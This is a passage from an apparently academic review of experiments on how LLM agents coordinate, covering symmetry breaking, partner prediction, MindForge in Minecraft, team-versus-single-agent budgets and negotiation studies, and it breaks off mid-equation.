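Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, give a general reason why identical agents get stuck. Suppose that two agents choose among K options independently, and each picks option k with the same probability pₖ. The probability that they choose differently is

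1 − Σ pₖ² ≤ 1 − 1/K

With two options, that is at most one half, which a coin toss already achieves. The limit holds at any depth of reasoning, as long as the agents reason alike from the same information. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) similarly argues that in a crowd, agents that draw the same conclusions from the same history act together and overload a shared resource, whereas independent random choices would keep the overloads predictable.

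Yuan and colleagues tested this with two agents that had ten steps to take eight items, without communicating. In one version, the agents had to divide the items, and neither got an item if both reached for it. In the other, they had to pick the same item at the same time. The predicting agents guessed their partner's next choice, chose their own item in response, and corrected their beliefs after each step. All the agents ran on the same Qwen3.5 model. One agent had the label Leader and the other Follower.

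| Pair | Success when dividing items | Success when taking items together |
|---|---|---|
| Two ReAct agents | 40.7% | 96.7% |
| Two predicting agents | 72.7% | 86.7% |
| ReAct first, predicting agent second | 97.3% | 88.7% |
| Predicting agent first, ReAct second | 74.0% | 94.7% |
| Two ReAct agents, one with its list of items reversed | 94.7% | 0.0% |

The mixed pair's 97.3% fits Mu and colleagues' finding that agents of adjacent orders work well together. But the same two agents reached only 74.0% with their positions swapped, so the match between their orders can't fully explain the result.

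In the last row, one agent's list is reversed, which breaks the symmetry between the agents without adding any social reasoning. This helped ReAct agents divide the items more than prediction did, but left them unable to choose the same item. The predicting agents guessed their partner's choice correctly only about 30% of the time when they had to divide the items, compared with over 90% when they had to choose the same one. Prediction seems to have helped them divide the items mainly because guessing made their choices differ.

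Predicting the partner helps more when the partner runs on a different model. Averaged over these two versions and a mixed one, predicting agents beat ReAct agents by 6 percentage points when both partners ran on the same model, by 16 points when the second agent ran on Gemma 4, and by 14 points when it ran on a smaller Qwen model. An agent that predicts a copy of itself mostly gets back its own intentions, so if the predictions contain some real understanding, they should help more with an unlike partner.

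Identical agents can also benefit from predicting each other. In Yuan and colleagues' version of Overcooked, where the agents were labelled Chef and Assistant, pairs of predicting agents delivered 41% more than pairs of ReAct agents, averaged over six difficulty levels. The labels and longer recipes may have given them more to predict than who would move first.

### When roles, rules or messages are enough

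If Agent A does the plates and Agent B does the pans, neither has to guess who will go to the sink. Yuan and colleagues' own method, Theory of Scene, applies this idea by prompting each agent to decide whether an item calls for dividing or joining, and then which part belongs to its role. The agents succeeded in 99.3% of the trials that required them to divide items and in all of those that required them to choose the same one.

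The method still needs something that distinguishes the agents. With identical descriptions and no randomness in the model's output, the agents divided the items successfully in 0.7% of trials. Numbering the agents raised this to 92.7%, and labeling them Leader and Follower raised it to 100%. But agents with these labels and no instruction to derive a division from them never completed the task without randomness.

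Adding the same questions to the predicting agents' prompts had mixed effects. When asked what an item requires, the agents divided items successfully in 91.3% of trials, up from 72.7%, but their success at taking items together fell from 86.7% to 68.7%. Each agent still based its final choice on a guess about its partner, and the two agents' guesses often disagreed.

Messages can also break the symmetry if the agents have enough time to settle on different plans. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) uses the dining philosophers problem, in which five agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each agent needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five pick up their left fork at once, nobody can eat and the table is deadlocked. The results below are for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

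| Condition | Runs ending in deadlock |
|---|---|
| Standard prompt, no messages | 90.0% |
| One round of messages before each action | 86.7% |
| Three rounds of messages | 0% |
| Instruction to think about what the others will do | 5.0% |
| Instruction to wait sometimes before taking a fork | 0% |
| Rule that tells alternate agents to start with different forks | 0% |
| Agents act one at a time | 0% |

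Agents that picked their actions at random deadlocked in only 13.3% of runs when all five acted at once, so the model's reasoning made deadlock more likely under the standard prompt. The instruction to think about others helped a great deal, even though all five agents were identical. Hasan and BusiReddyGari don't establish why. Thinking about the danger may have led some agents to wait, and randomness in the model's output may have decided which ones. The fork rule still worked better, with 0.73 meals per time step compared with 0.59, and it needs no extra model calls. Three rounds of messages take four to five times as many calls.

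A shared convention would also help, but language models often assume one that does not exist. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which one player sees a cat or a dog and can signal to the other with a lamp, but the players have not agreed which animal "on" means. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. The first player can instead remove a wall so that the partner sees the animal, for a safe 5 points. Gemini 3 Pro treated "on" as the natural signal for a cat, but GPT-5.2 took it to mean a dog.

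GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time. When it was told that its partner was an identical copy, it did so only about 5% of the time. Instead, it turned on the lamp regardless of which animal it saw, so the signal carried no information. Newer models are not reliably better. GPT-5.6 Sol removes the wall far less often than GPT-5.2.

Hayler and colleagues got the agents to take the safe option consistently by giving both the same written principles of coordination. But when Yuan and colleagues tested a version of these principles on their own tasks, the agents divided the items in only 57.3% of trials, because the principles make agents cautious about arbitrary conventions, and dividing the items requires an arbitrary rule about who takes what.

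### Beliefs about others when roles are already clear

Agents that have different jobs or take turns avoid this problem, which makes it easier to see what understanding adds. *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Kostka and Chudziak, 2026) simulates a city where three agents supply the districts with food, medicine and security. Each agent handles one resource, takes up to seven turns and shares its plans in messages. The score is the average health of the districts at the end.

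Kostka and Chudziak switched two components on and off. With the theory-of-mind component, an agent writes down what the others will probably do. With the internal-beliefs component, it writes down its own view of the situation, which software translates into logical statements and checks for contradictions. If the check fails, the agent gets an explanation and can revise its beliefs, with up to three attempts in all.

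The results depended on the language model. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored high in every version. They may have gained little because they could already read the others' plans in the messages. GPT-3.5 Turbo improved with both components. Llama 3.1 8B did best with theory of mind alone, and adding internal beliefs made it worse. Kostka and Chudziak suspect that weaker models make false predictions and struggle with several kinds of reasoning at once. They ran no formal significance tests, so the smaller differences may be noise.

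Reasoning about other players' beliefs is harder to avoid in Hanabi. Players build five coloured stacks of cards in ascending order, for a maximum of 25 points. They see everyone's cards except their own, and can give only a limited number of hints about colour or rank. For *LLM-HANABI*, Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) had 14 models play 30 to 50 games each, with five copies of the same model in each game.

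Whenever a player gave a hint, it wrote down its reason and how it expected the recipient to interpret the hint. The recipient wrote down why it thought it had received the hint. A language model then graded how well the recipient's interpretation matched the hinter's real reason (first-order inference) and the hinter's prediction (second-order inference).

Across the 14 models, first-order inference correlated with the game score at 0.76 and second-order inference at 0.58. Liang and colleagues conclude that interpreting a partner correctly matters more than predicting how the partner will interpret you. The evidence for that ranking is thin, because with only 14 models, a standard test on the published averages gives a p-value of about 0.11 for the difference between the two correlations. The second-order grade also falls when the recipient misreads a clear hint, which is not the hinter's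 error.

The experiment also did not remove either kind of inference, so a generally stronger model may do better at both the explanations and the game. Good explanations did not guarantee good play. Llama 3.3 70B had the second-best grade for second-order inference but scored only 7.2 out of 100 in the game. The best player, DeepSeek-R1, scored 30, equivalent to 7.5 cards out of 25.

*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports much better play from 17 models in games with two to five players. The best averaged around 15 to 18 out of 25, compared with about 18 to 23 for experienced people. The study also changed what the models knew about each other's knowledge. A richer prompt listed what every player could deduce about their own cards and included strategy advice and an instruction to calculate probabilities before acting.

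This prompt raised the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-3-mini by 2.7 points on average. It lowered the scores of nearly all the models not trained for extended reasoning, including Claude Sonnet 3.7, which lost 4.1 points. The gains may not have come from the list of deductions. In ten runs of one five-player game, Grok-3-mini averaged 14.5 with an earlier prompt that included the list and 15.4 without the list. It averaged 16.1 with the full prompt, which included the list and told the model to reason from it step by step.

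## Working with others compared with working alone

Nobody can play Hanabi alone, so the experiments with it had no solitary player for comparison. Minecraft allows one, because a single agent can dig, build and craft. Voyager, the solitary Minecraft agent with a library of skills written as code, does this well when it runs on GPT-4. *MindForge* (Lică, Colle and colleagues, 2024) reports that Voyager made wooden tools after an average of 6 rounds of prompting, stone tools after 11 and iron tools after 21, and that it succeeded in all three runs. AutoGPT needed 92, 92 and 135 rounds. ReAct and Reflexion never made a wooden tool, even with GPT-4. None of these agents has a partner, so the differences come from the individual layer.

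Voyager also depends heavily on its language model. Lică and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 3.1 8B, three open models from 2023 and 2024. With these models, the agent collected a single block of dirt in only 4% to 27% of trials, while with GPT-4 it always succeeded. Some attempts failed because the agent wrote faulty code, others because it held false beliefs, such as that digging up dirt requires a tool. Lică and colleagues built MindForge to find out whether such an agent could improve by working with others.

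### How MindForge extends Voyager

Voyager has a curriculum that proposes tasks, a skill library, and a loop that writes code, runs it and revises it after feedback. MindForge keeps all three and adds beliefs, conversation and more memory.

A separate model call writes each of four kinds of belief. They concern what the agent perceives, how to do the task, what it has learned from conversation, and what its partner knows and wants. Their form comes from BigToM, a template for writing theory-of-mind test stories, which links four elements:

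percept → belief

belief + desire → action

The agent describes itself and each partner in terms of percepts, beliefs, desires and actions. In the kitchen, Agent B did not see Agent A move the scissors (percept), so it thinks they are still in the left-hand drawer (belief). It wants to open a packet (desire), so it will go to that drawer (action). The published prompts are looser than this template. They contain the conversation and the model's earlier beliefs, and instruct the model to produce a new set of beliefs about the other agent. Unlike Hypothetical Minds, the system does not score those beliefs on whether they predict anything.

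Agents talk only after one of them has failed at a task, and each conversation has six messages. Before replying, an agent uses one model call to update its beliefs about its partner and a second to describe the situation from the partner's point of view, including what the partner probably needs. It then writes its message with that description in the prompt.

MindForge has three kinds of memory. Episodic memory stores details about partners and failed attempts, and the software summarizes the five most relevant failures before the next attempt. Semantic memory holds general knowledge as questions and answers. One agent's answer for how to get a log was to use an axe, until a conversation changed it to punching the tree with bare hands. Procedural memory is Voyager's skill library, renamed. Most of this memory belongs to the individual layer, even when the content came from someone else.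 The social layer consists of the beliefs about the partner and the step that takes the partner's perspective.

### What the partner added

Lică and colleagues counted how many of 24 agents collected a block of dirt or wood within four attempts. They measured an action in the game, whereas most of *Project Sid*'s tests scored what agents wrote.

| Model and block | Voyager | MindForge, alone | MindForge, with GPT-4 | MindForge, with an agent on the same model |
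|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, dirt | 7% | 38% | 54% | 33% |
| Mixtral 8x7B, dirt | 27% | 29% | 67% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, dirt | 4% | 13% | 17% | 4% |
| Mistral 7B, wood | 4% | 33% | 46% | 21% |
| Mixtral 8x7B, wood | 27% | 50% | 71% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, wood | 7% | 7% | 13% | 7% |

One trial is worth about 4 percentage points, so many of these differences are small. Still, the columns separate gains made without a partner from gains made with GPT-4's help. Mistral 7B gained about 30 points on each task without a partner, roughly twice what GPT-4's help then added. Almost all of Mixtral's gain on the dirt task came from GPT-4's help.

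In the last column, the agents could still converse, take each other's perspective and hold beliefs about each other, but neither knew more than the other. None of the six results improved on working alone, and four were worse. Lică and colleagues compare this to the blind leading the blind. With these models, at least, the social layer helped only when one partner knew more than the other.

A human expert helped far more than GPT-4 did, adding 46 to 58 points on the dirt task. The expert was one of the researchers, and Lică and colleagues note that the human could look directly at the other agent's beliefs, while GPT-4 could not. Better information may therefore explain part of the human's advantage.

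The best-known results concern Minecraft's technology tree, the sequence from wooden to stone to iron tools. With GPT-4 as a partner, MindForge agents running on open models reached three times as many milestones as Voyager and collected 2.3 times as many different items. On Llama 3.1 70B, Voyager got no further than wooden tools. MindForge without a partner also made stone tools in two of three runs. With GPT-4's help, it made stone tools in all three runs and iron tools in two. Iron tools were therefore the only one of the two extra milestones that required a partner.

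The GPT-4 partner could probably have finished sooner alone. The pair took an average of 120 rounds to make iron tools, compared with 21 for Voyager running on GPT-4. On wooden tools, MindForge and GPT-4's advice each slowed the weaker model, Llama 3.1 70B. It needed 19 rounds running Voyager, 50 as a solitary MindForge agent and 62 as a MindForge agent with GPT-4's advice.

### Advice, perspective taking and memory

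One ablation separates perspective taking from expert advice. GPT-4 still gave advice, but skipped the step that describes the partner's point of view. After three conversations, 54% of the agents had collected dirt, compared with 67% with the step and 29% with no conversation. Advice alone therefore added 25 percentage points, and perspective taking added another 13.

This is the right comparison, but the 13-point difference is only three trials out of 24 and could easily be due to chance. The full version also makes an extra model call for every reply, and that computation might explain some of the gain. Lică and colleagues also compared their structured beliefs with a simpler two-step prompt for taking someone's perspective. After three conversations, the structured version was ahead by one trial on each of two harder tasks, crafting a pickaxe and mining iron.

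Perspective taking can also mislead an expert. In a published example, GPT-4 writes that its partner "knows that a wooden axe is necessary for mining logs". No axe is necessary, so GPT-4 recorded the partner's mistake as knowledge. In a sample conversation, the expert first tells the weaker agent to mine a nearby log. When the agent replies that it has no axe, the expert explains how to make one from planks, which come from the log the agent is trying to mine. This is the reverse of egocentric projection, because the expert adopts its partner's belief instead of correcting it.

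Memory's contribution is harder to determine. Without episodic memory, Mixtral succeeded in one fewer trial on each task, and Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in one more trial on the dirt task. Episodic memory therefore explains little of what MindForge agents achieved when working alone. The rest must come from the explicit beliefs, the semantic memory or the additional model calls, but no test separates their effects.

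Semantic memory preserved some of the advice. Agents that had worked with a partner later collected dirt in 35% of trials on average when working alone, up from 26%. They also improved at collecting wood, from 30% to 39%, although the earlier conversations had been about a different task. Once advice is in memory, an agent can use it without modelling the agent that gave it. Training was less effective. Mistral 7B running Voyager still collected dirt in only 7% of trials after fine-tuning on records of GPT-4 at work.

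Pairs of Mixtral agents that had first worked with GPT-4, and still had its advice in their memories, raised their success rate from 62% to 79% after seven turns of conversation. Mixtral pairs without this preparation did no better than one agent, so the gain may not show that equals can teach each other. Extra attempts may also have helped. The usual four attempts leave room for only three conversations, so if each turn was a full conversation, the prepared pairs probably had more attempts than usual.

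Lică and colleagues connect this result to Condorcet's jury theorem. If voters are independent and each is right with probability p, a majority of three is right with probability 3p² − 2p³. The majority is right with probability 0.68 when p is 0.62, but only 0.20 when p is 0.29, so pooling opinions helps when voters are usually right and hurts when they are usually wrong. MindForge's results follow a similar pattern, but its agents don't vote, and two agents running on the same model are likely to share mistakes.

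All the weak models in these tests date from 2023 or 2024. A newer model of the same size may already know that dirt requires no tool, and an expert would then have less to correct. Weak models may also not recognize that they need an expert. When Lică and colleagues let agents ask for help before trying, Mistral 7B never did.

### When one model writes every speaker

Cooperation can also be simulated by having one model write the whole conversation. *Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) compares this with using separate agents in Sotopia, a set of 90 social scenarios in which each character has a private goal. In one scenario, Naomi has driven for five hours and wants Lena to take over, but Lena wants to rest.

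The experiment had three conditions. In the first, a single model was given both characters' goals and secrets and wrote all the lines. In the second, each character had its own agent, which was given only that character's private information. The third also used separate agents, called "mind readers", but each was given the other's goals and secrets as well. Zhou and colleagues ran 450 simulations per condition with GPT-3.5 and again with Mixtral. GPT-4 rated how well the characters achieved their goals, from 0 to 10.

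Separate agents with private information scored significantly lower than either of the other groups. The reason is clearest in a task where two strangers have to find a mutual friend. A single writer can compare both lists of friends and have one character mention the right name, while separate agents have to ask each other. The mind readers did about as well as the single writer on this task, so the ordinary agents did worse because they lacked information about each other.

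Let g_A and g_B be the private goals of A and B, and d₁, d₂, … the lines of dialogue. A single writer samples the whole conversation from p(d₁, d₂, … | g_A, g_B), so even A's first line can depend on B's goal. A separate agent samples A's line from p(dₜ | g_A, d₁, …, dₜ₋₁), where B's goal matters only through what B has already said or done. This agent needs social reasoning to infer B's goal, which the single writer is given. A fluent conversation from a single writer therefore does not show that it can reason socially.

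When characters bargained over second-hand goods, separate agents that knew each other's goals still scored significantly below a single model that wrote both sides. The single model can simply decide that the two sides will agree, and its characters always reached a deal. Separate agents tended to walk away when agreement looked unlikely.

Human raters also found the scripts more natural than the separate agents' wordy exchanges. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 1,252 scripted conversations, but it improved only a little when it had to play one character without knowing the other's goal. This objection applies less to conversations in Smallville, because the software writes each line from the speaker's own memories.

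Much newer models still perform worse when they no longer have all the facts. Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, tested 19 recent models on 240 team tasks. They first had each model work alone with all the facts, and counted a team task only if the model had passed this solo test. Some tasks are negotiations, such as dividing food, water and firewood between two groups of campers to maximise their combined value. The flagship models of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic found the best split in every run when they worked alone and could see both sides' needs, but in 84% of runs with a cooperative teammate.

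When the teammate pushed for its own split and threatened to leave, the models fully succeeded in only 14% of runs, though the agreements still had 95% of the best possible value on average. The models asked about the teammate's needs in 99% of these runs, so they had not overlooked what it wanted. Across all task types and all 19 models, 46% of failures came after the model had shown that it recognized the problem, and it is not clear that a better model of the partner would have prevented those failures.

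### One agent or a team on the same budget

In the negotiations, the lone model had more information than the team member. Other researchers have tried to give one agent and a team the same tools and the same amount of computation. In the largest comparison, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on six benchmarks, in 260 combinations of model, benchmark and design. They used four team designs: workers that never communicated, workers under a coordinator, workers that debated as equals, and workers under a coordinator with some direct talk between them. The table shows how the worst and best designs changed the success rate relative to one agent.

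| Task | Worst team design | Best team design |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | −35% | +9% |
| Office work | −11% | +6% |
| Command-line tasks | −19% | +2% |
| Fixing software | −15% | −2% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

The average change was −0.3%. Teams did well in finance because several agents could study regulatory news, company filings and business operations at the same time. Crafting is a short sequence in which each step depends on the last. To make a diorite wall, the single agent looked up the recipe, put the stone in place and crafted the wall. The team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although all the agents could already see the inventory.

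Having a partner hurt performance in this version of Minecraft but helped in MindForge's, probably because of what the partner knew. In MindForge, GPT-4 could correct the weaker model's beliefs about dirt. In the crafting task, all the agents ran on similar models and saw the same things, so they had little to tell each other.

It is unclear how equal the budgets were. Kim and colleagues state that they matched the total number of reasoning tokens, but their own efficiency figures imply that the most elaborate team design used almost five times as many tokens per task as the single agent. The teams' losses in crafting still count under Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's rule, since the single agent won without using more tokens. Their gains in finance are less certain. Workers that never communicated raised the success rate from 0.35 to about 0.55, and a coordinator raised it to 0.63, so most of the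 improvement came from having several agents search at once.

Kim and colleagues also conclude that using a team stops improving results once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The evidence for a general threshold is weaker than they suggest. In their regression, the term that represents this effect is no longer significant (p = 0.105) when the analysis accounts for similarity among results from the same benchmark. The term they cite as robust shows only that tasks a single agent does well on are also easier for teams.

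Smaller studies mostly find ties or an advantage for the single agent. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) compares a team with one agent at the same number of model calls, and the difference of 0.015 in success rate was not significant. A team with two to three times as much computation only matched the single agent. Tran and Kiela found that a single agent matched or beat five kinds of team, with one exception. When they replaced 70% of the words in the context with random ones, a chain of agents that worked in steps did better than the single agent. Adding irrelevant sentences, a milder disturbance, never put the chain ahead.

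On questions that only the chain or only the single agent answered correctly, the chain usually went wrong by straying too far from the question, and the single agent by exploring too little. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the single agent answered 124 of these questions correctly and the chain answered 72.

None of these studies tests a social layer. Kim and colleagues define an agent by its language model, its tools, its memory and a rule that chooses its next action from its own history, with nothing that represents a teammate. The team designs differ in who sends messages to whom, so a win or a loss is evidence about dividing the work and communicating, but not about agents that model each other.

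### Teams that share what they discover

The case for using teams is stronger when their members can discover new information. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, gave agents twelve tasks, such as speeding up programs for graphics chips and writing formal proofs. Each agent worked for twelve hours and could have its solutions scored automatically. The main model was Qwen3.8-27B, a recent open model. Agents in a team had no roles or leader, but could post to a shared forum.

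A team's score is that of its best solution, so the fair comparison is with the best of ten agents working separately. On a task of classifying graph nodes, the best of ten separate agents scored 69.1 on average, and a team of ten scored 79.0. Teams scored higher in this comparison on eight of the twelve tasks. Giving a single agent more time did not make up the difference on the graph task, where doubling its session from six to twelve hours raised its average score only from 52.0 to 52.7.

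With 100 agents to spend, one can run 100 separately, put them all in one team, or form ten teams of ten and keep the best result. Wang and colleagues explain the choice with a simple model. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N independent results is

μ + σ · a_N

where a_N is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution, about 2.51 for N = 100 and 1.54 for N = 10. On the graph task, separate agents have a mean of 52.1 and a standard deviation of 11.8, so the best of 100 should score about 52.1 + 11.8 × 2.51 = 81.7. For teams of ten, the figures are 79.0 and 8.5, and the best of ten teams should score about 79.0 + 8.5 × 1.54 = 92.1. The teams give up some of the benefit of many tries, but their higher mean more than makes up for it. The model predicts an advantage of 13%, and the measured one was 17%.

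Over all twelve tasks, ten teams of ten agents scored 27% higher than 100 agents working separately, and they did better on ten of the tasks. Wang and colleagues also tried a single team of 100 on four tasks, and it did worse than the ten small teams on all four. They suspect that the large team's members copied each other until they were all working on one solution.

These comparisons hold agent-hours fixed but not tokens, and rest on ten or eleven team runs per task. They are compatible with the results on question answering, where the single agent could already read everything relevant. In these tasks, each experiment produces a score that no other agent has seen yet, so communication can add information.

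The forum posts mostly report what an agent tried and how well it scored, often with a tag such as WIN or FAIL. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. Replacing the forum with a manager that assigned work and collected reports made the teams perform worse. On a task about tracing groundwater pollution, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, below the leaderless teams' average of 76.5. The workers had to wait for the manager and could not see each other's findings. The leaderless agents had no component for modelling their teammates, but they hardly needed one to use the forum, because a faster program helps an agent regardless of who wrote it.

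## Whether predictions about a partner are correct and useful

Two agents doing household chores can easily reach for the same plate, so they have more reason to think about each other than a forum of test scores gives them. In the household experiment by Szlatincsán and colleagues, a simulated human and a robot could be separately allowed to see each other, share knowledge of objects or predict each other's next action. Only prediction adds a social layer, and turning it on nearly always made the agents worse at their task.

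### Seeing, sharing and predicting

Both agents in a pair ran on the same language model, which was either the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, a compressed version of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or DeepSeek V3.2. In the table, wasted effort is the number of unnecessary object moves relative to all actions, and a step is the simulator's unit of time. The baseline for the seeing and sharing columns is agents with all three switches off. The last column gives the range across the four on/off combinations of the other two switches.

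| Model | Wasted effort without and with seeing the partner | Steps without and with shared knowledge | Change in success rate from prediction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.3% → 58.5% | 4,214 → 4,914 | −5.9 to +1.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 39.4% → 36.5% | 3,056 → 3,041 | −4.8 to −3.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 44.3% → 33.0% | 4,118 → 3,081 | −4.4 to −2.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38.2% → 28.1% | 3,857 → 2,951 | −7.1 to −2.4 |

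Seeing the partner reduced wasted effort with every model, by about a quarter for Gemini and DeepSeek. Sharing knowledge of objects shortened the work by 25% for Gemini and 23% for DeepSeek, but hardly changed the share of tasks they completed. With the small Llama model, sharing this knowledge lowered the success rate from 60.9% to 54.3%. Szlatincsán and colleagues suspect that this model couldn't infer why objects had moved, since the shared record doesn't show who moved them. When the Llama agents could also see each other, their success rate rose to 62.3%, the model's highest.

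The switch that lets an agent see its partner also reveals the objects in the partner's view, so the benefit might have come from those objects. A control with the two Llama models makes this unlikely. In it, both agents always knew where every object was, so the partner's view gave them no new information about objects. Seeing the partner's activity still lowered wasted effort, from 60.0% to 54.8% for the small model and from 35.6% to 31.5% for the large one, but it did not raise either model's success rate. Most of the wasted effort also remained when the agents knew where every object was, so they mainly duplicated work because they didn't take account of each other.

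Prediction lowered the success rate in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and setting, by 2.1 to 7.1 points. It raised the rate by 1.9 points for the small Llama model with shared knowledge and no view of its partner. Each combination was run once on the 1,000 tasks, which gives each success rate a standard error of 1.2 to 1.6 points, so some of the smaller drops could be noise. Noise is a less likely explanation for the overall pattern, because if prediction had no effect and the 16 comparisons were independent, a result this lopsided would occur about once in 2,000 experiments. However, the comparisons are not fully independent, because they share the same tasks, four models and one way of asking for a prediction.

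The agents mentioned their partner in 10% to 53% of their reasoning steps without prediction, and in 55% to 100% with it. More mentions went with better results only when they were unprompted. The models that made the most unprompted mentions were also the best at the tasks, probably because they were the stronger models. The agents did not divide the work differently with prediction. The robot completed between 52% and 61% of the subtasks in all 32 runs, regardless of the switch settings.

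### How often the predictions were right

Szlatincsán and colleagues scored the predictions in two ways. Suppose the robot is carrying a cup to the table, and the human predicts that it will walk to the table. This prediction is correct under the lenient score because the robot is already walking there. Under the strict score, the only correct prediction is the robot's next action, putting the cup down.

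When the agents had to find objects themselves, the best score for naming the type of action was 55.8% under lenient scoring and 35.4% under strict scoring. Only 23.2% of the predictions in that best case also named the right object and place. On average, strict scores were more than a third lower than lenient ones, so a good part of the apparent foresight was recognizing what the partner was already doing. Even with complete knowledge of the objects, the Llama agents named the wrong type of next action more than half the time.

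At that accuracy, a prediction has to be very valuable when it is right. Let p be the probability that it is right, G the gain in that case, and L the loss when it is wrong. Prediction then pays only if

p · G > (1 − p) · L

With p = 0.354, the gain from a correct prediction has to be more than 1.8 times the loss from a wrong one. In the kitchen, a correct prediction might save Agent A a walk to the dishwasher. A wrong one might lead it to leave the plates for Agent B when Agent B has gone to the sink, so nobody clears them.

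Szlatincsán and colleagues think errors of this kind explain much of the damage. With prediction on, wasted effort fell in 11 of the 16 comparisons, which suggests the agents gave way to each other too readily rather than colliding. DeepSeek's results also fit this explanation. As its robot's lenient accuracy rose from 27.9% to 37.1%, 43.8% and 49.0% across the four settings, the loss from prediction shrank from 7.1 points to 6.6, 5.2 and 2.4. However, Gemini followed this pattern only loosely, and the Llama models did not follow it at all.

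Asking for a prediction may also have interfered with planning. It lengthened the prompt, partly by adding a description of the partner's tools. The team also limited every answer to 250 tokens, which had to cover the reasoning about both agents, the prediction and the agent's own action. No condition used the longer prompt without asking for a prediction, so the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

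Prompt length alone does not explain DeepSeek's results well, because seeing the partner made its prompts even longer but reduced the harm from prediction. Overload is a more plausible explanation for the small Llama model. Even when it had the location of everything, asking it to predict delayed its robot's first successful pick-up from step 421 to step 1,054 and lowered its success rate by 6.2 points. The large Llama model's success rate fell by only 1.6 points under the same conditions.

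Knowing a partner's next move can still help. Sivakumaran and colleagues' Overcooked agents did much better when the software gave them their partner's intention and next action. Hypothetical Minds did well with predictions it had first tested, whereas nothing in the household experiment checked whether an agent's earlier predictions had come true. The household agents also lacked reflection and a long-term memory of their partner, and each pair's history ended with the task. The experiment therefore tested prediction between agents that had just met, which is probably when it is least reliable.

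By the strict score, Gemini predicted its partner best when the two agents shared their knowledge of objects but could not see each other. Szlatincsán and colleagues suggest that Gemini based its predictions on what it would do in its partner's place. This shortcut works well when two copies of one model have the same goal and the same information. It should produce wrong predictions in a negotiation, where the two sides have different goals.

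### Negotiations with a known best answer

To check whether one agent has understood another, researchers need to know the right answer. *Project Sid*'s likeability test had to use a language model's rating of a personality description as a substitute. In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead gave each agent exact preferences, hidden from the other side.

Two agents negotiate a job offer or a supply contract with five issues, each with five possible outcomes. Each agent has a private table that lists the points it gets for each outcome, up to a total of 100, and the minimum score that makes a deal worth accepting. The agents exchange messages and full proposals until one accepts. Since there are only 5⁵ = 3,125 possible deals, software can score all of them and find the best.

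A smaller example, with invented numbers, shows what Li and colleagues looked for. A candidate and an employer have to agree on pay, holidays and a start date. The candidate gets 50 points for high pay, 30 for long holidays and 20 for starting in May. The employer gets 30 points for low pay, 50 for short holidays and 20 for starting in May. All other outcomes earn no points.

| Deal | Candidate | Employer | Total |
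|---|---|---|---|
| High pay, short holidays, May | 70 | 70 | 140 |
| High pay, short holidays, September | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Low pay, long holidays, May | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| High pay, long holidays, May | 100 | 20 | 120 |

The start date is a *compatible issue*, because both sides want May. But if the candidate assumes that the employer prefers September, it may offer September as a concession, and both lose 20 points. People make this mistake too, and psychologists call it the incompatibility bias.

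A deal is on the *Pareto frontier* if no other deal would give one side more without giving the other less. The two deals worth 100 points in total are not on it, since the deal worth 140 is better for both sides. The deal worth 120 is lopsided, but it is on the frontier because any change would leave the candidate with fewer points. To reach the frontier, the agents have to find out which issues matter most to each side and trade accordingly.

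Li and colleagues ran 160 negotiations between two unnamed families of models. The agents reached agreement in 154 of them (96.2%), after about six turns on average. Only one of those agreements (0.7%) lay on the frontier. On average, the agreements lost 20.5% of the points that the two sides could have had between them, and 76.6% missed the best outcome on the compatible issue. Deception was not the main cause, since agents told to describe their priorities truthfully lost nearly as much as agents allowed to mislead.

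The figure of 0.7% needs a baseline, because an agreement can be fairly good and still miss the frontier. Li and colleagues used a deal chosen at random from those both sides would accept. Such a deal is on the frontier 1.1% of the time, settles the compatible issue in the best way 24.8% of the time, and loses 24.1% of the joint value. The agents' agreements lost 3.7 points less than random deals in the same scenarios, but the agents were no better than chance at reaching the frontier or noticing what both sides wanted.

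### Mistaking one's own preferences for the partner's

To find out what a reader could learn from the negotiations, Li and colleagues gave 2,880 probes based on the fixed transcripts to a single language model, which they also leave unnamed. Each probe contained a transcript and a private point table, and most required the model to report the other side's priorities.

The model read the transcript from one negotiator's position and correctly named the other side's top priority 51.2% of the time. A random guess among the five issues would be right 20% of the time, and assuming that both sides had the same top priority would never be right, because they never did. The model was therefore inferring something from the conversation. Its estimates of the other side's minimum acceptable score were much less accurate, with an average error of 22.9 points. Its confidence in its guess about the top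 priority was almost as high when the guess was wrong (0.52) as when it was right (0.54).

In the main test, the model read the same transcripts in the role of an outsider with its own interest in such deals. The outsider's point table either matched the preferences of the negotiator it was asked about or had the opposite priorities. Although the transcripts were identical in both versions, accuracy on the negotiator's top priority was 66.6% with the matching table and 51.6% with the opposite one.

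This gap of 15 points is evidence of egocentric projection. Let w be the negotiator's true preferences, T the transcript and r the reader's own table. If the reader has no reason to think that its table resembles the negotiator's, its estimate should satisfy

P(w | T, r) = P(w | T)

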